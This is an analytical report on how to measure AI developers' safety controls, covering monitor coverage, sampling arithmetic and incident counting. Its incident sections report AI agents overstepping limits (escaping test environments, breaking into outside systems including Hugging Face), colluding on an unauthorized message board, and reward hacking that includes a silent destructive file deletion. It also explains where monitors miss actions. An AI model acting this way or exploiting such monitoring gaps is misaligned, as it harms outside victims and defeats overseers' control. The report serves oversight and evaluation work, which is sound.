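Like the SaferAI study, the Index is good at tracking promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The Index is less useful as a guide for customers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in production.

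Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that directly tests how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Some of the tests use common tricks to get around refusals. A model's score should fall if its safeguards stop working. But the index covers models that answer requests, so it provides little evidence about agents with access to a developer's own systems.

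### Do better grades predict less harm?

Grading would be easier to defend if organizations with good grades later had fewer accidents. The evidence comes from other industries and is moderately encouraging, but most of it concerns harms that are common enough to count.

OHSAS 18001 is a standard for workplace safety management, and auditors certify workplaces that meet it. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) comb 
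ines certification records with US injury data. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than similar ones that did not. After certification, their injury and illness cases fell by about another 20% relative to the comparison group. A customer who picks a certified supplier will therefore get a safer one on average.

An earlier study, *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010), found a smaller safety benefit. It compared nearly 1,000 California companies, some that had adopted the ISO 9001 quality standard and similar ones that had not. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but total injury costs did not. Adopters were also much more likely to stay in business, and their sales grew faster. The standard may have caused these differences, or better-run companies may have been more likely to adopt it. Researchers can match companies on size,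 industry and past injuries, but they can't easily match them on whether a new chief executive has just started to take safety seriously.

Random selection solves this problem. California chose some workplaces for safety inspections by lottery, and *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than similar workplaces that were not chosen. This is good evidence for inspections, in which an official visits the site and can impose a fine, but it does not show that a grade has the same effect. Certificates, unlike these inspections, are also voluntary.

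*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 software products from one company, using the Capability Maturity Model, the forerunner of today's CMMI. A 1% increase in process maturity was associated with about a 1.6% increase in product quality, measured by defects. Because all the products came from the same company, differences between companies can't explain the result, but other things at the company may have improved at the same time.

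The evidence on security breaches is thinner. The British government reports that organizations with the controls required by its Cyber Essentials certificate make 92% fewer insurance claims. That figure doesn't adjust for other differences between organizations, and careful ones are more likely to apply. The certificate also checks five kinds of technical control, such as firewalls and software updates, so it is closer to a test of whether controls are in place than to a maturity grade.

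In their systematic review, *The effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (2007), Robson and colleagues found mostly favorable results but judged the evidence too weak to recommend for or against such systems. The later certification study strengthens the case somewhat. Good processes probably reduce everyday injuries and defects modestly. Whether they also prevent catastrophes is much less certain. Catastrophes are rare, which is why people want to grade processes, but their rarity also makes it hard to check the grades against results. Everyday injuries are a doubtful substitute measure, given Hopkins's warning that personal safety and process safety are different.

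For AI frameworks, the link between higher scores and less harm is still an assumption. Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between the median company and the combined best practice could make AI substantially safer "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". They suggest that future work compare companies' documented commitments with what they actually do.

### What a low score can rule out

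Defenders of grading can accept nearly all of this criticism and still argue that a low score is informative, because some practices are necessary for control even if they aren't sufficient. They reply that a high score was never meant to prove that controls work. A developer with no list of its agents can't know whether its monitor covers all of them, however good the monitor is, and a company that never tests its filters has no grounds for telling its board that they work.

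This is a good argument for looking at individual practices, but a weaker one for combining them into a single score. Under C2M2's cumulative rule, one missing approval step can put an otherwise careful organization at level 0. Under a weighted average, a company can offset a missing inventory with good marks for transparency. A board would learn more from a list of missing necessary practices than from either score.

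The reply is also weaker when the scorer has only documents. All 12 companies in the SaferAI study scored between 0 and 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. Anthropic had described one way of looking for such risks, open-ended red-teaming, in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because the policy did not mention it and the company might have stopped doing it. They acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices and sparse documentation could score too low. They answer that companies should document these practices publicly, so a low score still means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. A low score is therefore a fair reason for outsiders to withhold trust, but it doesn't establish that the company lacks the control.

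Someone with access to the company could check whether its low score is right. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could ask to see the results of the company's last open-ended search for new risks. If nobody there could produce any, the low score would be right.

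## The case for measuring control coverage

An auditor who has confirmed that a company monitors its agents will next want to know how much of their activity the monitor reads. The company can usually give a percentage by dividing the number of actions the monitor examined last month by the number its agents took. It often has both numbers in its logs already. Measuring coverage this way doesn't require waiting for an accident or judging whether a policy is well written.

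Coverage also changes when protection changes. If a company switched off every filter, the filters' coverage would drop to zero, but SaferAI's score for the company's written safeguards would stay the same. A figure below 100% also helps identify which gaps to fix, because whoever calculated it should know which activity the control does not cover. If a board hears that the monitor does not cover 9% of agent actions, it can ask which tools those actions come from and what it would cost to connect those tools to the monitor.

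These arguments are strong, but their strength depends on which percentage the company reports. A developer could truthfully report that it examines 91% of its agents' actions even though its monitor addresses only about a third of the exposure.

### From a listed tool to a stopped action

AI developers watch their internal agents partly through offline monitoring, in which an AI model reads transcripts of agents' past actions and passes suspicious ones to people. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from GovAI, asks companies to report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, what fraction of planted attacks reach a human reviewer, what fraction of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. These figures, combined with an inventory of tools, are nearly enough to trace a harmful action from where it happens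 to when someone stops it.

The company first has to know the tool exists. Cybersecurity teams have the same problem with equipment and accounts. Suppose a team reports that 98% of employee accounts require multi-factor login, meaning a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. If the team's list leaves out the accounts on an old server, the true figure is lower, and an attacker may need only one of them. It also matters whether the other 2% belong to interns or administrators. An AI developer likewise needs a complete list of the places where its agents run.

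Some controls also cover tools that nobody has listed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which should stop an unlisted agent on those clusters from reaching the internet. But monitors that someone has to connect to each tool will probably miss the unlisted ones.

For each listed surface, the company then needs to know what share of activity the monitor examines, which may be all of it or a random sample. The company should count the activity that the monitor actually examined, because a monitor can fail for a week even after engineers have connected it to a tool.

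The monitor also has to recognize harmful actions when it reads them. OpenAI and Anthropic test this with synthetic attacks, transcripts their staff construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned AI might do. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags everything employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. Both kinds of test also depend on how closely the examples resemble what a misbehaving agent would do, and nobody knows that very well.

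Finally, someone has to act in time. A delay like the 2.5 hours before OpenAI's flagged run ended might be acceptable if an agent is slowly corrupting a dataset, since engineers can restore an earlier copy, but it is far too long if the agent is sending confidential files to an outside server. The time limit therefore has to depend on the type of harm, and a single company-wide average response time won't be much help.

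People can also see a problem and do nothing about it. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorization as early as late May 2026, but that nobody escalated its significance. Anthropic found a similar weakness in how it reviewed training environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

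With recognition and response as separate steps, the earlier formula for exposure removed becomes:

*share of exposure covered = the sum, over all surfaces, of (the surface's share of total exposure × share examined × share recognized × share acted on in time)*

A surface's exposure is its number of actions times a harm weight. Exposure counts as covered only if every step succeeds. Each later percentage is based on what passed the previous step, so the share recognized is the percentage of examined harmful actions that the monitor recognized. A monitor that someone has to connect examines no actions on an unlisted surface.

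### A month of agent actions

A developer's agents might take 1,000,000 actions in a month. Most are on coding tools, where mistakes are usually easy to undo. Some are on a research cluster, where agents can affect how the company trains its next model. The rest are on a tool that one team built for itself and nobody added to the inventory.

| Surface | Actions | Harm weight | Exposure | Share examined | Exposure examined |
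|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tools | 900,000 | 1 | 900,000 | 100% | 900,000 |
| Research cluster | 90,000 | 10 | 900,000 | 5% | 45,000 |
| Unlisted tool | 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 2,000,000 | | 945,000 |

The company knows of 990,000 actions, and its monitor examined 904,500 of them, or 91.4%. When the actions are weighted by possible harm, they total 2,000,000, and the monitor examined 945,000 of that, or 47.25%. If the monitor recognizes 80% of the harmful actions it examines and staff respond in time to 90% of those, the company covers 0.4725 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 34.0%, of its exposure.

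The company could not calculate the 34.0% figure because it doesn't know about the unlisted tool. It would leave that tool out of the total and get 37.8%. For this reason, even a developer that weights its figures honestly will tend to report coverage that is somewhat too high.

The weighted figure is much better than the 91.4% for deciding what to do next. Suppose the company can make only one improvement. Examining half of the research cluster's actions instead of 5% would raise covered exposure from 34.0% to 48.6%. Finding the unlisted tool and examining everything on it would raise it to 41.2%, with the same recognition and response rates. Training the monitor to recognize 90% of harmful actions rather than 80% would raise it to 38.3%. A director who saw only the 91.4% might reasonably conclude that the monitor needed little more work. The weighted figure also drops when protection is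 lost. If the monitor on the coding tools failed for the month, covered exposure would fall to 1.6%.

Someone made up the weights, and nobody can measure whether a bad action on the research cluster is ten times as harmful as one on a coding tool. If the right weight is 5, the company covers 42.9% of its exposure, and if it is 20, only 24.6%. A board should treat the figure as a rough range and ask to see the weights. The order of priorities is more stable than the total, since the research cluster is the largest gap at all three weights. Reporting only the share of actions covered doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives every action a weight of 1.

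The share can also improve while the situation gets worse. Suppose the coding agents take twice as many actions the next month and nothing else changes. The covered share of exposure rises from 34.0% to 45.8%, although no control has improved. The amount of uncovered exposure grows by 19%, because the monitor still misses some of what happens on the coding tools. This could easily happen at a real developer, since agent use is growing quickly. Reporting the amount of uncovered exposure next to the percentage would show the increase.

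The inventory creates a worse incentive. If the company discovers the unlisted tool, its reported coverage falls from 37.8% to 34.0%, even though it now knows more and no agent has become more dangerous. A manager whose bonus depended on the figure would have a reason not to look. One remedy is to recalculate the earlier months with the tool included, as companies restate their accounts after finding an error. The board would then see a correction to past figures instead of an apparent decline. Anthropic has had to disclose broadly similar gaps, in its contractors' traffic and in a group of agents that it was not logging.

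Estimating harm from coverage also requires knowing how often agents do something harmful, which belongs in statements of remaining risk.

### When a sample is enough

A developer might defend the 5% on the research cluster by pointing out that a sample can catch a persistent problem. Suppose a monitor examines a random 1% of actions and recognizes 80% of the harmful ones it reads. Its chance of catching any one bad action is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8%. But an agent with a persistent problem will usually repeat the bad action. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one of *n* bad actions is 1 − 0.992ⁿ.

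| Bad actions | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 500 | 98% |

On average, the monitor would first catch the 125th. That may be acceptable for a fault that does a little damage each time, such as an agent that skips a required test. Engineers can then fix the cause for all users, including those whose traffic was never monitored. Sampling also saves money that the company could spend on examining its most dangerous surfaces in full.

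A low sampling rate is also much better than no sampling, because a monitor that never reads a surface will miss a behavior there no matter how often it recurs. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a monitor should have a small random chance of reading each output, however harmless it looks.

The defense fails when one action is enough to do serious damage. An agent that copies a model's weights to an outside server needs to succeed only once, and a 1% sample will miss it 99.2% of the time. Even when an offline monitor catches the copying, it does so after the weights have left. For irreversible acts, developers need a control that examines every action and can block it beforehand. In August, Anthropic described such a classifier for its model tests. It detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a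 person.

The arithmetic also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, which they may not be. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of harmful action, and the monitor always recognizes four and never the fifth. Its recognition rate is still 80%, but it would miss the fifth kind however many times an agent repeated it. Averaged over all five kinds, the chance of catching at least one of 500 repeats drops from 98% to about 79%, and more repeats can't raise it above 80%.

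Misses like these are plausible in AI monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build their monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share blind spots with the agents it monitors. A report should therefore give the recognition rate for each kind of harmful action, since a monitor that averages 80% could still never recognize one kind.

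Anthropic's sampling has missed rare events. On July 23, 2026, the company began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. At the invented rates above, the chance of catching at least one of three incidents is about 2.4%.

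Anthropic could find the incidents in July because it still had the transcripts. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) says that recent incidents at several companies were easier to notice because they left a great deal of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. Once a company learns what to look for, it can go back and check activity it did not examine at the time, but only if it recorded that activity. The share of activity a company records is therefore worth reporting separately from the share it examines. Rein adds that such records help only if the agents cannot tamper with them, and wants companies to treat the systems that store and display them as critical to security.

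### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

As far as GovAI's researchers know, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published information about their offline monitoring.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. Its monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, could read everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning. The company sent more severe cases to people within 30 minutes. The remaining traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups, which OpenAI was working to include.

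This is an impressive figure, and OpenAI was open about what it left out. But the total includes only coding traffic inside the company, not customers' use of OpenAI's products or any internal agents that do other kinds of work. The figure resembles the 100% for the coding tools in the invented month, where a reader would still need to know about the research cluster.

Outside researchers later tried to measure coverage more broadly. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company for three weeks from July 21. According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), METR estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models through one of its main interfaces was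 eligible for monitoring, compared with 99.2% for Codex, the company's coding agent.

The share outside monitoring was therefore 0.8% of one total and between 6% and 25% of the other, at the same company in the same month. A reader can infer little about a company's agents from its best-monitored tool. The difference doesn't make OpenAI's March figure wrong, since it covered only coding. The estimates are also for "eligible" traffic, so the share that the monitor actually examined could have been lower.

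METR's range suggests that coverage can be measured now, but only roughly. The researchers could read OpenAI's code and interview about a dozen of its staff, yet their estimate spans 19 percentage points, with substantial uncertainty beyond that. An outsider can probably tell whether a company monitors most of its agent activity or very little, but not whether it monitors 85% or 90%. The estimate is also out of date. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system at the time and that the exercise did not establish what the expanded version covers.

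Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, by contrast, gave several sampling rates, which Mowshowitz quotes. They ranged from all traffic on some internal surfaces to a fraction of a percent on others. Anthropic did not monitor some kinds of use, though it logged most of them.

Anthropic's range is arguably more useful than OpenAI's single figure, even though the single figure looks better at first glance, because the range shows readers that protection is uneven and lets them ask whether the thinly sampled surfaces are harmless. Some apparently were not, since the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating all occurred in traffic it sampled very lightly. A company-wide average would have hidden this gap in coverage, since most of the traffic could have been on surfaces that the monitor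 read in full.

A company can reasonably withhold some details from the public. According to the same post, Anthropic omitted its monitoring system's specific weaknesses from the public version to keep them out of search engines and the training data for future models. A board or an auditor can see the full breakdown without that danger, while the public gets the range and the total.

Neither company discloses enough for a reader to work through the whole formula. Outsiders know something about the share examined at each company and less about the share that the monitors recognize. GovAI concludes in its summary that outsiders can't assess how effective either company's monitoring is overall. They can't rank the two companies either, for the same reason and because the companies' percentages are of different totals.

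### Coverage since August

Anthropic said in an April 2026 risk update that it hoped to "improve the coverage of internal monitoring". On August 31 it reported that it had expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", meaning agents that run on its most advanced models. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended.

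If the expansion reached the surfaces Anthropic had sampled least, it may have reduced exposure more than any milestone the company completed this year. But "most" could mean 55% or 95%, and monitoring that covers a form of usage may still include only a small sample of it. Anthropic had published sampling rates the same month, so it could presumably have published the new rates in the same format.

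A further expansion in November concerned customers with zero data retention. Without stored records, Anthropic struggles to detect misuse spread across many innocent-looking requests. The security blog post compares this to the usual case for keeping logs in cybersecurity, where a system that checks events one at a time will miss a campaign. It also says that Anthropic caught several real attacks made through customers' compromised accounts only by looking across many requests over time.

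Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a product now in public beta. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the product flags possible misuse across many requests while the conversation data stays in the customer's cloud storage. Customers investigate the alerts themselves, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

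The beta should increase the share of activity that some monitor examines. Whether anyone acts in time now depends on the customers. A bank with a security team on duty all night will respond faster than a small firm where alerts go to an inbox. Anthropic could report how many zero-retention customers have turned the product on, weighted by usage. To also report on responses, it would need customers to share what they did about the alerts.

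Outside evaluators may soon press companies for firmer figures. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose six claims about monitoring that independent evaluators working inside a developer should test. The first two are that monitors run in all internal deployment contexts and that they would detect an agent operating without permission. A claim about all contexts is stricter than one about most, and an evaluator can disprove it by finding one agent without a monitor.

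Anthropic's most ambitious coverage target is the Roadmap's "eyes on everything" goal. Anthropic wants AI to search central records of its critical development activities for security threats and for concerning behavior by employees or AI systems. This would help with both the inventory and the share examined. However, the goal has no percentage, Anthropic describes it as "moving toward" that state, and the company must itself decide which activities are critical.

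Even full coverage is weak evidence of safety unless the control suits the harm. Anthropic signs all of its internal token traffic, but the signatures would not reveal an agent deleting a database, because the agent's commands would be genuine outputs with valid signatures. Anyone claiming "eyes on everything" therefore needs to state precisely what the analysis is supposed to catch.

Anthropic could make the goal testable by finalizing its list of critical activities before the deadline. For each activity, it could then report what share it records, what share AI analyzes and how many planted problems the analysis finds. Without those figures, Anthropic could declare the goal met after recording everything and analyzing 5% of it, the rate at which the invented developer examined its research cluster.

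## The case for counting incidents

Engineers can plant only the test problems they have thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of these later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

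In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists the risks it had designed its network controls to address, such as uncontrolled outbound traffic and connections to prohibited sites. The list does not include agents organizing among themselves. A coverage figure based on that list could have been 100% and still left out the message board.

### What incidents reveal

Controls exist to prevent incidents, so an incident is the most direct evidence of whether they work. Milestones, maturity levels and coverage figures mostly describe the early steps between introducing a control and preventing an incident, and readers have to assume that the later steps work. After an incident, readers know that one of those later steps failed, and investigators can work out which.

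Investigators can also find the causes of incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some of these tasks may have had no solution, but the agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ideas. This problem is fairly easy to fix. Anthropic now asks organizations that run hacking tests on its models to first confirm that each challenge can be solved.

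A published incident can prompt other companies to look for the same problem, which a list of completed milestones is unlikely to do. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's July review of its own hacking tests, which turned up three break-ins at outside organizations. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. OpenAI disclosed two more cases the same day, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

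Companies also find it harder to overlook an incident with a victim. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

Most of this value comes from the account of what happened and why. A board may receive only a number, such as "no serious incidents this quarter", which is much less informative.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a developer's agents complete 100,000 tasks without an incident. If incidents happen independently at a rate of *p* per task, the chance of a clean record over *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often report the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, called the 95% upper bound. When the rate is small, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The clean record is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/100,000, or 0.003%. A company whose agents do a million tasks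 a month could expect up to about 30 incidents a month at that rate.

This assumes that the company notices every incident. If it notices only a fraction *d*, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). A company that notices 2% of incidents learns as much from 100,000 tasks as it would from 2,000 tasks in which it noticed every incident. The bound rises to 0.15%, or 1,500 incidents a month.

Anthropic's hacking tests show how far wrong the simple version can be. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Before the review, the company knew of no break-ins during these runs, so the simple rule would have given an upper bound of 0.0021%. The review found six runs with break-ins, a rate of 0.0043%, which is twice the supposed maximum. (Four of the six came from the same test scenario,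 so they weren't independent either.)

A clean record also becomes less relevant when the company changes its models, because the old model's record is only indirect evidence about the new one. A developer that gives its agents a new model every few months has to start again each time with a small *n*.

Small counts have much the same problem as zero. Many American companies track their total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work, or about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) calculates that a company with one injury in 200,000 hours should report a range of 0.18 to 5.66, because a company with an underlying rate anywhere in that range could record one injury by chance. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate doubles,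 but the change is not statistically significant. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place.

They also analyzed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. The paper gives the total as 3.26 trillion hours worked. That is probably an error, perhaps for 3.26 billion, because it would require more than 100 million full-time workers. The researchers fitted a model to each company's history and tested its predictions. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, so they describe the rate as 96% to 98% random. Past rates predicted future rates reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data.

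AI developers could collect data on minor failures much faster, since their agents may do more tasks in a week than a construction company works hours in a year. Serious incidents are still too rare for a quarterly count to show a trend.

Hallowell and colleagues found no association between a company's injury rate and its deaths, and concluded that the two occur for different reasons. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because deaths are also rare and the study could have missed a modest link. Still, the study gives no support to managers who treat a falling injury rate as a sign that fatal accidents are becoming less likely. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) later proposed a different measure, close to control coverage, that checks whether controls are in place for the hazards most able to kill.

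### Counting the wrong incidents

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

BP had been tracking injuries, and in 2007 the Baker panel said the company had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence of process safety. Slips, cuts and falls are much more common than explosions, so they dominate an injury rate. The measures that prevent them, such as handrails and gloves, don't stop a tower from overfilling.

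The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious events, and that liquid levels had run high during most startups of the unit. The refinery's owners had not properly investigated these warnings. An injury count would have left out any release that hurt nobody.

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main standards body, developed a set of process safety indicators at the board's recommendation. It published them in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754). The indicators have four tiers, and the right-hand column below shows how an AI developer might adapt them.

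| Tier | In a refinery | A possible equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with serious consequences, or above a set quantity | Agents enter or damage outsiders' systems |
| 2 | A smaller release | Agents get past a control and reach internal systems they should not, with limited damage |
| 3 | A demand on a safety system, such as a relief valve opening | The last safeguard blocks an agent trying to leave its test environment |
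| 4 | Weak operating discipline, such as overdue inspections | Staff start a test without checking that the environment is sealed |

Companies publicly report events in the top two tiers, using common definitions, and use the lower two tiers mainly to manage their own sites. A large enough release is a Tier 1 event even if the wind carries it away and nobody is hurt, so the count also reflects harm that could have happened.

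Grading by potential harm would help AI developers in the same way. In a quarterly total, a rude chatbot answer and an agent gaining administrator access to a research system could each count as one incident. In the tiered version, the agent's access is at least Tier 2. OpenAI's agents gained that kind of access on June 26, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Who noticed, and when

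OpenAI's two accounts describe several earlier occasions when someone at the company or one of its monitoring tools detected part of what the agents were doing.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
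| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | A second alert followed an outage, and responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
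| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer checking on its own data |
| July 19 | A third alert flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests, linked them to Hugging Face on July 20 and went public on July 21 |

The June 27 alert is the most troubling. Responders had identified the message board by then, but leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know it existed. Agents were back on the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI writes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Stopping the test in June might have prevented the intrusion, though the agents later used a different weakness to get out.

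A director who followed OpenAI's incident count would have learned little from it in June. The count would have been zero if it included only events that staff judged serious enough to stop a test. METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so outsiders have only the company's explanation of why the warnings were not passed on further.

Anthropic had no comparable alerts. It started its review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April. It told its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it initially reached had not noticed anything. In one case, an outside software registry had automatically removed a malicious file within about an hour, but nobody traced the file to Anthropic.

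In all four runs against one organization, the model eventually stated explicitly in its reasoning that the system was real, but this did not lead it to stop the attack. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test environment was open to the internet. Mowshowitz sarcastically paraphrases Anthropic's argument as a claim that its monitoring would catch badly misbehaving models, and replies that Anthropic failed to notice these incidents until events at OpenAI led it to look.

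In a letter to Anthropic, Congressman Casar (2026) makes a similar objection and complains that the company did not fully answer questions about when staff must escalate an incident to leadership. Casar had also asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container, and which periods, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. An outsider would need both answers to calculate a rate from the three incidents.

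Even the number of incidents depends on the counting rule. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack, which involved 700 agents, as one incident, while Anthropic describes six runs as three incidents. OpenAI had disclosed a separate case on July 20, saying it had paused a pre-release model that left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Ranking the companies by their totals would mostly reflect how they divide up events and how hard they have searched for them.

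### Counts that rise with detection

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to the January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The July edition reports 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. The increase may reflect more misuse, but it may also reflect more users, more fake accounts or better detection. Anthropic does not explain the increase or give the total number of accounts.

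Users appealed about 3.5% of the bans in each period. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6%, which suggests the newer bans included more mistakes. But users successfully appealed only 0.4% of the bans in 2026, so known mistakes account for very little of the increase.

The same page shows how much a count can depend on the detection method. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for material not already in databases of known images. Without that classifier, the count would have been about 13% lower, even though no less abuse would have occurred. Reviewing a random sample of accounts every quarter with the same method would give a more useful trend.

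Public databases have this problem too, because they depend on what people choose to publish. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI and uses AI to classify them. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, the monitor's entry for coverage of Anthropic's August Risk Report, classifies the story as a "hazard", meaning a risk of future harm, on the grounds that no harm had yet occurred. Yet the entry's summary mentions recent cyber incidents. Whichever label is right, Anthropic has an entry because it published a frank report, and a company that published nothing would not have one.

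*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Nobody has verified the complaints. An AI model sorted them by type and severity, rating 121 as severe and 1,468 as negligible. Such a collection is a good place to look for kinds of failure that a developer has not planned for. It can't show how common these failures are, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint, and programmers are probably much more likely to post on these sites than other users are.

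### Failure rates in tests

Testers avoid many of these problems because they decide how many tasks to run and can examine every result. They can also repeat a rare situation hundreds of times. The safety testing company Gray Swan publishes such results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which AI researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without telling anyone.

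The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, and a customer choosing between these models should take them seriously.

The figures are less useful for estimating how often agents will cause harm. Each is an average over the scenarios, so a model could score 0.8% by cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If a company's agents mostly do work like that one scenario, the average is 25 times too low for them. Gray Swan sensibly keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents customers from checking how closely the scenarios match their own work.

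Results also depend on the setup. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models attack the surrounding infrastructure during hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but a board can learn little from a low rate in one setup about agents that staff run in another.

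Working with other agents can change behavior just as much. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the system had accepted the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A test of agents working alone could therefore have missed much of what went wrong on OpenAI's message board.

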